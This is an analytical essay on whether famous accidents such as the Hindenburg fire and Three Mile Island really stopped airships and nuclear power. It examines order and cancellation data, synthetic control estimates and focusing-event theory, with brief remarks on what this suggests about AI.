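# Accidents and public backlash that halted technologies, and what they suggest about AI

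## How to tell whether an accident stopped a technology

Several technologies stopped spreading soon after a well-known accident. Passenger airships went out of service after the German airship Hindenburg burned in 1937. Nuclear power suffered setbacks after accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011). Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, crashed in 2000 and left service in 2003. Writers on AI policy now study such cases to ask whether a bad enough accident would slow AI too. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), for instance, lists nuclear meltdowns, oil spills and medical scandals alongside the policies that followed them.

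The order of events is usually clear, but historians and economists disagree about the cause in most of these cases. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, and a surprising amount comes from people counting different things.

### What can stall

A technology's trajectory is how its performance, cost or spread changes over time, measured by a stated quantity such as the number of reactors in operation. A stall is a lasting drop in that quantity's growth, whether or not an accident caused it.

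A technology can stall in three different areas: deployment, research and the capability frontier. Deployment means building, selling or using the technology. Research means working out how to do it better, and patents, papers and budgets give a rough measure of it. The capability frontier is the best performance anyone has achieved, including in systems not on sale, so it can stop advancing but can never fall. It may stop because nobody knows how to go further or because nobody will pay for the next machine.

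Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, try to measure all three for Three Mile Island. They estimate that without the accident the United States would have about 200 more reactors (deployment), patents on getting energy from nuclear sources would be worth about $3 billion more (research), and reactors would be about three times as powerful (frontier). They propose that harsher regulation stopped construction, which removed the market for new designs, so research dwindled and reactors stayed smaller than they would have been.

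The last step is the weakest, because it depends on the claim that accumulated patents determine how big a reactor can be. Poberejsky and Gex themselves report that the largest designs had nearly reached 1.5 gigawatts by the late 1970s. According to the clean-energy news site RenewEconomy, builders began work on 11 reactors in 2025 with a combined 12 gigawatts, or about 1.1 each, and nine of the 11 were in China, where construction has not stopped. The loss of American research may have held everyone back, but it seems at least as likely that buyers do not want a four-gigawatt reactor.

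### Which quantity to count

Deployment alone can be measured in several ways, including the number of plants ordered, started, completed or operating each year. The World Nuclear Industry Status Report of 2019, as quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, gives a different peak year for each of five measures of nuclear power: construction starts in 1976, reactors under construction in 1979, share of the world's electricity in 1996, reactors in operation in 2002 and electricity generated in 2006. The choice of measure can therefore determine whether the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island looks like the turning point.

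The same choice affects how nuclear power looks today. RenewEconomy reported 404 reactors in operation at the start of 2026, 34 below the peak. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts world nuclear capacity at 420 gigawatts, unchanged over the year. The *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026), from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, reports record output in 2025, but a share of world electricity that has fallen from around 17% to 9%. Output is at a record despite there being fewer reactors because each one produces more on average, and nuclear's share has fallen because the world uses far more electricity.

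The most common mistake comes from the pipeline, which is the set of projects ordered or begun but not finished. Suppose a country orders ten plants a year, each plant takes ten years to build, and none ever closes. Orders stop in year 0, after twenty years at this rate.

| Start of year | Orders placed that year | Under construction | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
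| 5 | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The industry has had no new customers since year 0, yet the number of plants in operation doubles over the next decade. An accident after year 0 had nothing to do with customers stopping, but its date affects how much damage it seems to have done to the industry. If it happens in year 5, it looks harmless, because the count keeps rising by ten a year for another five years. If it happens in year 12, the chart shows decades of growth before the accident and none after it, so the accident seems to have ended the growth.

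A careful reader might notice that the curve flattened two years before the second accident. The timing is harder to see in real curves because construction times vary. The three reactors that joined the grid in 2025 took between 62 and 163 months to build, according to the World Nuclear Association, and a spread that wide turns a sharp bend in the curve into a gradual one lasting many years. Plants already under construction can also hide a real effect. If an accident in year 0 had frightened away every customer, the number of working plants would not have shown it for a decade.

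*The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes this mistake when it uses a chart of plant numbers to argue that Chernobyl ended nuclear construction in the United States. No American construction project had started since Three Mile Island, seven years earlier, so Chernobyl could have delayed or killed plants already in the pipeline but could not have ended new starts. Worldwide figures also show the lag between starting construction and bringing a reactor on line. Construction starts peaked at 44 in 1976, according to the Austrian ministry BMK, and 33 reactors came on line in 1985.

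Orders are the earliest signal, but they are cheap to place and fairly cheap to cancel, so the useful figure is orders minus cancellations, read alongside construction starts. Construction delays matter too. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the slowdown after Chernobyl to longer construction delays in democracies. A count of orders would miss these delays, and a count of reactors under construction could mislead, since slower building keeps more plants on the list.

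### Rival explanations, and what would favour each

If the right measure falls after an accident, the accident may have caused the stall by scaring off customers or by prompting rules that made the technology too expensive. In that case, orders should be strong until the accident and drop soon after it. They should stay strong in places that faced the same prices and interest rates but that the accident did not affect.

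Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, looked for this pattern in annual data on reactor capacity under construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. The study found that Chernobyl had a negative effect worldwide, but that Three Mile Island and a 1969 accident at Lucens in Switzerland did not. An earlier model by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, which Csereklyei describes, found a significant effect for Three Mile Island, so the statistical work does not settle whether that accident had an effect.

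Alternatively, the accident may have ended a technology that was already failing. The evidence for this is a downturn that began before the accident and had an economic cause that would have continued anyway. Csereklyei notes that reactor construction starts worldwide had dropped significantly from 1977, when interest rates were high and demand for new power stations was weak. Hultman and Koomey make a similar case for the United States, where 40% of all reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the other 60% came afterwards. Industries sometimes recover from downturns, so one also has to show that this industry would not have recovered if the accident had not happened.

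The accident may also have given regulators, competitors or opponents an opportunity to get restrictions they had wanted for years. If so, the response should depend more on how well organised those groups were than on how much harm the accident did or how near it was. The restrictions should also resemble proposals drafted before the accident.

In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) found that fossil-fuel interest groups gave more to candidates for the US Congress after Chernobyl, and that their donations became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power. Qian had already found that nuclear power slowed more in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves, a pattern that is hard to explain by fear alone. The donations are more ambiguous evidence, since an interest group may pay politicians to change their votes or may reward those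 who already agree with it.

An event can give a technology's opponents an opening even if it doesn't involve that technology. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease, which had nothing to do with genetic engineering, as an event that helped opponents of genetically modified crops in Europe. Opposition to the crops rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. However, in the same list, AI Impacts also attributes this rise to the cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, and doesn't separate the effects of the two events.

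These explanations can overlap. If opponents would have lost without the accident, then the accident was a cause of the stall, even though their opposition was also necessary. If an industry was already in decline, an accident may still have ended it ten years early. It is therefore better to ask how many plants or flights the accident prevented, and for how many years, than to ask whether it stopped the technology.

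### Focusing events

The American political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis, disaster, powerful symbol or policymaker's personal experience that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), he defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals a possible future harm, concentrates that harm on a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time.

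An accident can't focus public attention on a technology unless people hear about it. In 1957 a store of high-level radioactive waste exploded at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. The accident is now rated six on the seven-level international scale of nuclear events, one level above Three Mile Island. But Csereklyei points out that Kyshtym was a military site and that the press in both the East and the West barely covered the explosion.

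Birkland's definition covers "potential" focusing events, so an event can meet every condition without changing policy, and many do. If policy change were part of the definition, a focusing event could not explain why policy changed. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but seldom lead to new laws, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that one-off events tend not to create opportunities for new policy, which arise as experience of a problem accumulates.

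When an accident does create a chance to change policy, the chance is brief, so people with a ready-made proposal have a large advantage. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, concludes that such events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but do not create new policies by themselves. If he is right, a historian of any of these accidents should look at which proposals already existed just before it happened.

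### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Whether an accident stopped a technology depends on what would have happened without the accident. Nobody can observe that, so the best anyone can do is find a comparable case that had no accident and see how it fared.

A single comparison country is seldom good enough. Synthetic control, a statistical method that Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, explains, builds a better one out of several. His example is the effect of reunification in 1990 on income per head in West Germany. No country was much like West Germany, but a blend of 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% the Netherlands resembled it closely in the years before 1990. The method takes that blend as an estimate of a West Germany that never reunified. In any later year,

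effect = actual outcome − (weight₁ × outcome₁ + weight₂ × outcome₂ + …),

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. A computer picks the weights using only data from before the event, which makes it harder for a researcher to choose the comparison that gives a pleasing answer. As a check, the researcher pretends that the event struck each of the other countries in turn. If gaps just as large appear where nothing happened, the original gap means little.

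Abadie requires several conditions that are hard to meet when the event is an accident. The accident must not affect the comparison countries, but news of a reactor accident crosses borders, and Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power after Three Mile Island. If Sweden is one of the comparison countries and builds less because of the accident, the method will understate the accident's effect. The effect also should not begin before the official date. Where it may have, Abadie advises using an earlier date.

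Two countries could have had the same number of reactors in 1979 even though one had many more on order and the other was losing orders. If a blend of other countries matches America on reactors built but not on orders, it will pull ahead of the real America even without an accident. This is a reason for caution about the 200 missing reactors that Poberejsky and Gex report, since they accept that American cancellations had begun before Three Mile Island. The method can't be used for airships or Concorde because too few operators flew them to make a blend.

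### The accidents that stopped nothing

Even a good estimate for a single case doesn't correct for how the cases were selected. The Hindenburg, Chernobyl and Concorde accidents are famous partly because the technology stopped afterwards, and accidents that didn't stop a technology get less attention.

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how badly studying only successes can mislead. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid economic growth had studied a handful of fast-growing countries, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept tight control of labour, so many scholars concluded that controlling labour helped growth. The relationship disappeared when Geddes scored developing countries in general, including slow growers, on the same trait. Many governments had repressed their workers and stayed poor. Differences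 in repression accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth, and more repression went with slightly slower growth.

*Nuclear Inertia* (Fuhrmann, 2011) describes a database of nearly 75 significant nuclear accidents between 1965 and 2000. Most people could name two of them, but few remember the 1983 reactor accident in Buenos Aires or the 1999 uncontrolled chain reaction at Tokaimura, Japan, which killed two workers. Official records also favor well-known accidents, because the international severity scale dates only from 1990 and its database includes earlier events only if they were spectacular. Even more accidents are overlooked outside nuclear power. Jet airliners, for example, have crashed many times while air travel kept growing.

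Famous cases can therefore show how an accident came to stop a technology, but any estimate of how often this happens will be too high if it is based on them.

Geddes adds that choosing where a history ends can bias it in the same way. The 2019 status report suggested that nuclear power output might have peaked in 2006, but output set a new record six years after the report.

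## The Hindenburg and the end of passenger airships, 1930–1940

The Hindenburg was a rigid airship, with a metal frame that held the hull in shape and 16 gas bags inside the frame that lifted it. The ship was 804 feet long and held 7 million cubic feet of hydrogen, which is cheap, very light and highly flammable. On 6 May 1937, after a crossing from Frankfurt, it caught fire while landing at the naval air station at Lakehurst, New Jersey, and the whole ship burned in 32 seconds. Of the 97 people aboard, 35 died, according to Grossman's *The Hindenburg Disaster*, and the fire also killed a man on the ground.

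Reporters and newsreel crews had come to cover the season's first flight from Frankfurt to the New York area. Herb Morrison, recording a commentary for radio, said "Oh, the humanity" as the ship fell. News agencies wired photographs around the world within hours, and cinemas worldwide showed the film.

The United States and Germany each held an inquiry. Knight's *A Comparative Digest of the Investigations and Findings* (1938), written for the US Bureau of Air Commerce, found that the two agreed on most points. Hydrogen had leaked near cells 4 and 5, towards the tail, and had mixed with air under the outer cover. A witness had seen the cover flutter there just before the fire, and the ship had been so heavy in the tail that the crew dropped water to level it. The German commission suggested that a snapped wire might have torn a cell, while the Americans did not suggest a cause for the leak.

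They also disagreed about the spark. The Germans thought the landing ropes had most likely drained the electric charge from the metal frame faster than from the wet outer cover, so that a spark jumped between the two. The Americans thought a brush discharge, the faint electrical glow also known as St Elmo's fire, was more likely. Neither inquiry found evidence of sabotage, though the Germans would not rule it out because they could not prove any other cause. Knight concluded that the cause was still unknown.

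Later experiments favour the German theory. According to Caltech, its professor Giapis charged a model of the ship's skin and grounded the frame beneath it. Nothing happened while the skin was dry, but powerful sparks appeared moments after he sprayed it with water to imitate that evening's rain. Smithsonian magazine's *What Really Felled the Hindenburg?* (2017) gives a rival theory from Addison Bain, a former NASA scientist, who blames flammable paint on the cover. Grossman rejects it, pointing out that hydrogen fires destroyed many other airships. Nobody has established why the hydrogen leaked.

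### Airships before 1937

Until then German passenger airships had made more than 2,000 commercial flights over some 30 years without an injury, by Grossman's count. The best-known ship, the Graf Zeppelin, began carrying passengers between Europe and the Americas in 1928. It flew round the world in 1929, and in 1930 it opened a regular route to Brazil that cut the journey from two weeks to three days.

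The Hindenburg joined it in 1936. Cartwright reports in *The Hindenburg Disaster* that the airship made 17 return trips across the Atlantic in its first season, carried 1,600 passengers and almost broke even. That is about 47 passengers per crossing on a ship that then had 50 berths, so it lost a little money even though it was nearly full. Over the winter its owners increased its berths to 72, which might have made it profitable. A sister ship was under construction, and a German–American consortium hoped to run a transatlantic service with four airships.

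The British airship R101 crashed in 1930, killing 48 people. When Germany was arranging to resume its airship service after the Hindenburg fire, Time magazine reported that Britain, France, Italy and the United States had all abandoned big airships.

The United States took longer to give up on airships. *What About the Airship?* (Miller, 2020) describes the process in detail. The US Navy wanted rigid airships to scout for the fleet across the Pacific. In April 1933 one of them, the Akron, crashed at sea, killing 73 people, including Admiral William Moffett, the head of naval aviation and the airship's chief supporter. Carl Vinson, who chaired the House naval committee, told a reporter that there would be no more. The chairman of the congressional investigation that followed loathed airships, but the investigation still recommended replacing the Akron and building a smaller ship for training,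 advice that Congress never acted on.

The Navy's other new airship, the Macon, broke up off California in February 1935. Only two of the 83 men aboard died, but this accident ended the programme. President Franklin Roosevelt said he would rather spend the money on long-range patrol planes. A scientific board still recommended building more airships in 1937, and the Navy's aviation bureau proposed a five-year programme costing $16.75 million. Roosevelt allowed only a training ship, limited it to a length that made it useless for carrying aircraft, and cancelled it in 1939.

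The smaller accident did more damage to the case for airships, despite killing fewer people, because the military now had alternatives. By 1935 the Navy had the Catalina flying boat, which could take over long-range scouting, and the Army had the B-17 bomber. These aircraft made it easier for critics to use the accidents against airships. In 1938 Congress spent $21 million on a single order for Catalinas, more than the whole proposed airship programme would have cost.

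### The helium refusal

The Hindenburg's designers had intended to use helium, which does not burn, but the United States had nearly all the world's supply. According to Takshashila's *US helium export ban and the Hindenburg disaster* (2025), a 1927 American law declared the gas a strategic resource and effectively banned its export, years before the Nazis took power. The Zeppelin company therefore used hydrogen and relied on careful handling. Passengers could smoke only in a pressurised room with an airlock and a single electric lighter.

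Helium would also have made the ship harder to run at a profit, because it has about 92% of hydrogen's lifting power. A passenger who recalled his 1936 crossing in Smithsonian magazine put the Hindenburg's takeoff weight at 240 tons, including 20 tons of passengers and freight. By those figures, a helium-filled Hindenburg would have lifted about 19 tons less. It would have had to give up nearly its entire payload or save the weight elsewhere, for instance by carrying less fuel.

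When Hugo Eckener, the Zeppelin company's technical chief, heard about the fire, he is said to have gasped, "We must have helium." At first he seemed likely to get it. On 25 May 1937, less than three weeks after the crash, Roosevelt endorsed a proposal from five cabinet secretaries, including Interior Secretary Harold Ickes, to allow helium sales for commercial airships (Roosevelt, 1937, *Recommendation on a Policy for Helium Export*). The secretaries argued that the United States could prevent military use by limiting the quantity, since an airship loses gas constantly and would soon be grounded without fresh supplies.

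Congress authorised helium sales, and Germany's quota for 1938 was 17.9 million cubic feet. That was enough to fill the Hindenburg's sister ship once, which took about 7 million, and to replace the roughly 300,000 it would lose on each of 36 crossings. The company planned to resume flights to America in June 1938. A German freighter carried empty cylinders to Texas to collect the first load.

The National Munitions Control Board approved the helium export in November 1937, and the Zeppelin company received a licence on 8 February 1938, but the cylinders stayed empty. Dominion's *Export of Helium* (1938), a New Zealand newspaper report from Washington, says that in March officials could not draft a contract that definitely ruled out military use.

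Ickes now opposed the sale he had recommended a year earlier, and the law required a six-member board to approve it unanimously. The other five members disagreed with Ickes, but *Helium Supplies* (1938), another newspaper report, describes Roosevelt in May as feeling powerless to overrule him. Eckener was deeply disappointed and did not see how the Zeppelins could keep flying. *Helium Ban* (1938) attributes the refusal mainly to Ickes's political ambitions, and reports that by July the heads of the Army and Navy had told Roosevelt the helium would give Germany nothing of military importance.

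Miller thinks Roosevelt probably contributed to Ickes's refusal, and cites Eckener's belief that Ickes knew exactly what the President wanted. Roosevelt had tried to start an airship line in the 1920s, but by the time Ickes refused, he preferred aeroplanes for both war and commerce.

The crash made hydrogen unacceptable for passengers, but it also persuaded Washington to reconsider its ten-year-old ban on helium exports. Ickes's veto then blocked those exports.

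The German government barred hydrogen airships from carrying paying passengers. The old Graf Zeppelin retired in the summer of 1937. The Hindenburg's sister ship, Graf Zeppelin II, flew but never entered transatlantic service. In August 1939 it spent two days off Britain listening for radar signals, according to *LZ-130 Graf Zeppelin*, a history of the ship. It made its last flight on 20 August, twelve days before Germany invaded Poland. In March 1940 Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, ordered both Graf Zeppelins scrapped, along with an even larger airship then under construction. On 6 May, three years to the day after the fire, army engineers blew up the company's hangars in Frankfurt.

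Passenger service thus stopped almost at once, while the building of new airships went on for nearly three more years.

### Airship and aeroplane compared

On 28 June 1939 Pan American Airways' Dixie Clipper, a Boeing 314 flying boat, left New York for Marseille. MiGFlug's *The Flying Boat That Shrank the Atlantic* calls this the first scheduled transatlantic passenger service by aeroplane. HistoryLink's *Boeing's Model 314 Clipper Flying Boat* describes it as filling the gap that the Hindenburg had left. The two craft compare as follows.

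| | Hindenburg, 1936–37 | Boeing 314, 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing time | 61.5 hours on its first flight to New York | About a day and a half of flying, New York to Marseille |
| Passengers | 50 berths, later 72 | 22 on the first service |
| Regular crew | 40 | About 11 |
| One-way fare | $400 | About $375 |
| Stops on the way | None | Azores and Lisbon |
| First scheduled North Atlantic passenger service | May 1936 | June 1939 |

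The crossing times slightly overstate the flying boat's advantage, because the prevailing wind helps aircraft going east and the Hindenburg's 61.5 hours were for a westbound flight. Even so, a faster craft can make more trips in a season, and the Boeing needed only about a quarter of the crew. The airship offered a dining room, a lounge with a piano, and a bed in a private cabin for nearly the same price.

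Aeroplanes might have served the North Atlantic sooner. In November 1935, more than three months before the Hindenburg first flew, Pan American's China Clipper made the first scheduled flight across the Pacific. Its longest leg, from San Francisco to Honolulu, was 2,400 miles, longer than the shortest crossing of the North Atlantic. Grossman argues that politics kept it off the Atlantic route, because Britain refused Pan American landing rights until Britain had a comparable aircraft.

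Even after the China Clipper's success, airships could fly farther and carry more than flying boats. The Clipper needed four stops to reach Manila. Harold Dick, who represented the American company Goodyear at the Zeppelin works, calculated that the Hindenburg could have made the same trip nonstop with nearly 100 people and 1.3 tons of mail aboard. The American Conservative's *How Crony Capitalism Killed the Zeppelin* notes that Pan American did not open nonstop flights between New York and London until 1957.

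### Whether the fire ended the passenger airship

The Hindenburg is often cited as an accident that destroyed confidence in a technology, and the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge has used it as a warning about AI. There is good evidence for the usual story. Germany's airship business was growing when the fire happened, with berths added, flights scheduled and ships on order, but paying passengers never crossed the Atlantic by airship again. Aeroplanes were not yet competing for those passengers, and for two years after the fire there was no scheduled passenger air service across the North Atlantic.

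Tom Crouch, a curator at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, takes the opposite view, that the age of the rigid airship had already passed. Grossman agrees, citing the cost of crews and ground facilities, the long series of accidents and the progress of the aeroplane. Nicholas, in *The Hindenburg Disaster and the End of the Airship Era*, combines the two accounts, arguing that the aeroplane had caught up technically and that the film ended public enthusiasm.

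The film of the Hindenburg disaster probably matters less than its fame suggests. The crashes of Britain's R101 and America's Akron each killed more people, and neither was filmed, yet both countries gave up large airships. The film may have sped up Germany's decision to do the same.

America's experience is also the best guide to what would have happened if Germany had got its helium. The United States had all the helium it wanted and used it in the Akron and Macon. Helium kept them from burning, but bad weather and weak structures destroyed them both. According to Miller, the Navy's General Board supported rigid airships until 1947 but never got another one. If hydrogen had been the airship's only serious problem, the United States should have built more.

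That comparison is limited, because a naval scout is a different product from a passenger ship and American voters had also seen the film. But the German service probably would not have lasted much longer even without the fire. The Hindenburg and its sister might have carried passengers through the 1937 and 1938 seasons and the summer of 1939. The war would then have stopped them, and afterwards they would have had to compete with much better aeroplanes. The fire therefore probably ended passenger airship service two or three seasons early. Those seasons might have made enough money to attract investors after the war, but the Hindenburg's failure to break even in 1936, when it flew nearly full, makes that less likely.

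Dick believed that airships were so far ahead of aeroplanes in the mid-1930s that the airlines' best way to beat them was to keep helium from the Germans. He had spent five years at the Zeppelin company, where he collected the notes, diaries and records behind *The golden age of the great passenger airships* (1985), which he later wrote with Douglas Robinson.

The first half of his argument holds up for long flights with heavy loads, though it leaves out speed and cost. The second half rests mainly on Dick's recollection that in July 1937 a British airship enthusiast, Captain J. A. Sinclair, told him that the British airline Imperial Airways had already made sure the Germans would get no helium. The American Conservative is sympathetic to the theory but concedes that it lacks hard documentary evidence.

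The dates also count against it. If Imperial Airways had settled the matter by July 1937, it is odd that an American board approved the export that November and that the Zeppelin company got a licence the following February. Airlines had a motive, and they may have lobbied without leaving records. But the lobbying Roosevelt complained about came from supporters of airships. He blamed the pressure for new naval airships on a few officers and a "very powerful lobby conducted by the rubber company", meaning Goodyear, Dick's employer.

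### Airships today

Nobody has built an airship larger than the Hindenburg since the 1930s. The largest flying today is Pathfinder 1, a rigid helium airship about 400 feet long, half the length of the Hindenburg. LTA Research, a company co-founded by Sergey Brin of Google, built it. LTA Research's *Pathfinder 1* describes the ship as a proof of concept for later models, which the company plans to develop in Akron, Ohio. The ship received a special airworthiness certificate from the US aviation regulator in 2023 and flew over San Francisco Bay in May 2025.

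On 27 October 2026, Pathfinder 1 landed away from its home airfield for the first time, at Salinas, also in California. LTA Research's *Pathfinder 1 Flies the Coast to Salinas* (2026) reports that the flight included the crew's longest stretch over open water, and that the pilots and engineers used it to collect data in damp sea air. By comparison, the Graf Zeppelin was making scheduled flights to Brazil 96 years earlier.

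Other modern airships do jobs for which staying in the air matters more than speed. The Zeppelin company still builds airships, mostly for sightseeing flights. In October 2026 the French company HyLight raised €13 million to expand a fleet that inspects infrastructure, according to *HyLight Raises 13 Million Euros to Scale Hydrogen Airship Fleet* (Comoglio, 2026). HyLight's airships use hydrogen, but they fly autonomously with nobody on board.

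## Three Mile Island and the end of American reactor orders, 1973–1996

In 1973 American electricity companies ordered 41 nuclear reactors. In 1978 they ordered two, and after that none for about 30 years. On 28 March 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, partly melted down, and many people still date the industry's decline from the accident. Utilities kept finishing reactors ordered during the boom long afterwards. The last to start up that century was Watts Bar 1 in Tennessee, in 1996.

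### The accident

At Three Mile Island, water under high pressure carried heat from the reactor core to steam generators, where a separate supply of water boiled and drove the turbine. At about 4 a.m. the pumps feeding that second supply stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor stops. Pressure rose around the core, and a relief valve opened to let off steam.

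The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, reports in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. Control room instruments showed it as closed, so no one noticed that cooling water was escaping as steam.

The vessel around the core had no water gauge, because in normal operation it was always full. The operators instead watched the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank, and took a high reading there to mean that water covered the core. Emergency pumps were adding water, and the pressuriser was at risk of filling completely, so the operators cut back the flow. They also switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to shake as the pressure dropped. The water level in the vessel fell, the core overheated and part of it melted.

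Very little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem above the usual background, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Anyone at the site boundary would have received less than 100 millirem, roughly what local people get from natural sources in a year. Investigators found no detectable effect on health. The damaged reactor never ran again, and its clean-up lasted until 1993. The undamaged Unit 1 later went back into service and ran until 2019.

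### The public and political reaction

Two days after the accident began, Walter Cronkite, the best-known newsreader in the country, told viewers that "the horror tonight is that it could get much worse". *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown, had opened about two weeks earlier. President Jimmy Carter, who had worked on naval reactors, toured the plant on 1 April. Poberejsky and Gex repeat an anecdote that Carter told his staff the accident was minor but would not say so in public because he feared the anti-nuclear wing of his party.

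The NRC says that public fear and distrust increased after the accident, but opposition was already strong enough to stop plants. A 1976 California law banned new plants until the federal government dealt with nuclear waste, and in 1978 it contributed to the cancellation of two reactors at Sundesert. Carter's position also changed less than it seems. Poberejsky and Gex contrast his support for faster licensing in March 1979 with his statement in April that nuclear power should be a last resort, but he had already used that phrase in a debate during the 1976 campaign.

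Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. According to Poberejsky and Gex, the Kemeny Commission called for abolishing the NRC and postponing new operating licences. The NRC survived but issued no operating licences for ten months, and it then required an approved evacuation plan before licensing a plant.

After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission paused operating licences, which plants need when they are nearly finished. That pause was short, and 52 of the 94 reactors under construction in March 1979 eventually received full-power licences. The commission also stopped issuing construction permits and did not authorise another new plant until 2012, but for most of that time nobody was ordering reactors.

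### Orders before the accident

The order and cancellation figures below come from *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a report by the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency. The report counts a reactor as ordered only when a utility has committed to buying the main reactor equipment.

| Year | Ordered | Cancelled | Cancelled after construction began | All orders to date, minus cancellations |
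|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 203 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 | 0 | 224 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 0 | 215 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 217 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 211 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 199 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 191 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 175 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 169 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 9 | 151 |

Reactor orders collapsed in 1975, four years before the accident. In three of the next four years, utilities cancelled more reactors than they ordered. By the end of 1978 they had cancelled 52, just over half of the 100 cancelled by the end of 1982. Hultman and Koomey's *Three Mile Island* (2013) puts the share cancelled before the accident at 40%, because it also counts cancellations after 1982.

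Hultman and Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, set out the argument more fully in a 2011 post, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?* They note that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973, and they give most weight to slower growth in demand. From about 1960 to the early 1970s, American electricity use grew about 7% a year, fast enough to double in ten years. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to about 3%, at which doubling takes more than 23 years. A utility that planned in 1972 for ten years of 7% growth, and got 3%, would have found demand in 1982 about a third below its forecast.

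Many utilities kept building, hoping fast growth would return, and ended up with far too many power stations. Utilities normally aim for 15–20% more capacity than they need at the busiest hour. By Koomey's figures, the national surplus reached 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, then stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984.

American interest rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, which was very hard on an industry that borrows for years before it sells anything. Koomey argues that these rates weaken the case for blaming the Three Mile Island accident, which is fair for the cancellations of the early 1980s. But they can't explain the collapse in orders, which happened well before rates peaked.

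The Energy Information Administration also collected the utilities' reasons for the 100 cancellations, and most reactors had more than one. Utilities cited lower forecasts of demand for about half the reactors and difficulty raising money for 44. They cited changing or uncertain regulation for 37, but never as the only reason. A company may prefer to blame its regulator or the economy for a bad investment, so the agency checked the reasons against industry data and confirmed that forecasts had fallen and that utilities had trouble raising money. Utilities cited regulation about as often before the accident as after it. The only reason that became noticeably more common in later years was that another source of power had become cheaper.

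Utilities cancelled only 39 coal and oil plants in the same 11 years, although weak demand should have hurt those plants too. According to the agency, utilities that were short of money cancelled nuclear plants first because they took longer to build, cost more and had less predictable final costs. Some of that unpredictability came from regulation, so it is hard to separate economics from safety rules as causes.

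It is also hard to treat the surplus as decisive, because much of the spare capacity burned oil or gas, which had become very expensive. The agency thought that many of the cancelled reactors would have saved the country money by replacing that capacity. A utility could have had good reason to finish a reactor it did not need, if it could borrow the money.

### Cancellations during construction

After the accident, utilities cancelled many more reactors that were already under construction. This is Poberejsky and Gex's best evidence that the accident made an existing decline much worse. They count 32 such cancellations between 1980 and 1984, but only three before the accident. The Energy Information Administration, which seems to use a stricter definition of construction, counted none before 1980 and 18 in the next three years.

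Abandoning a reactor at that stage is expensive. Power Magazine (2018) puts the cost of Forked River 1 in New Jersey, cancelled in 1980, at $414 million. The accident is an especially plausible cause of that cancellation because the company building Forked River also owned part of Three Mile Island. The owner of Shearon Harris in North Carolina dropped two reactors there in 1981 because of costly safety upgrades and weakening demand, according to Power Magazine.

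The number of half-built reactors that utilities cancelled would probably have risen even without the accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities with too many reactors on order first cancelled those that existed only on paper, which cost the least to give up. The Energy Information Administration found that they had done this, and that no paper reactors were left by 1980. By then, reactors ordered in 1973 and 1974 had also had time to reach construction, so a utility that still had too many had to cancel one that was further along.

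American tax law also made late cancellations less costly. A utility could write off its investment in the year it cancelled a plant, and it often recovered much of the rest from its customers. In the most common arrangement, investors paid only about a third of the cost. The agency noted that the write-off encouraged utilities to cancel plants later than they otherwise would have.

Total cancellations are a fairer comparison because they do not depend on how far along each reactor was. They rose from nine a year in 1974–78 to about 13 a year in 1980–82, a much smaller increase than the one from three to 32. Interest rates also peaked during the later period.

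The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, could borrow when private companies could not, but it still cancelled four reactors in 1982, citing lower forecasts of demand.

### The missing 200 reactors

Poberejsky and Gex estimated the 200 missing reactors with a synthetic control, which compares the United States with a blend of other countries. Their count seems to include reactors under construction.

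| Year | United States | Blend of other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 78 | 49 |
| 1980 | 119 | 116 |
| 1990 | 114 | 199 |
| 2000 | 105 | 225 |
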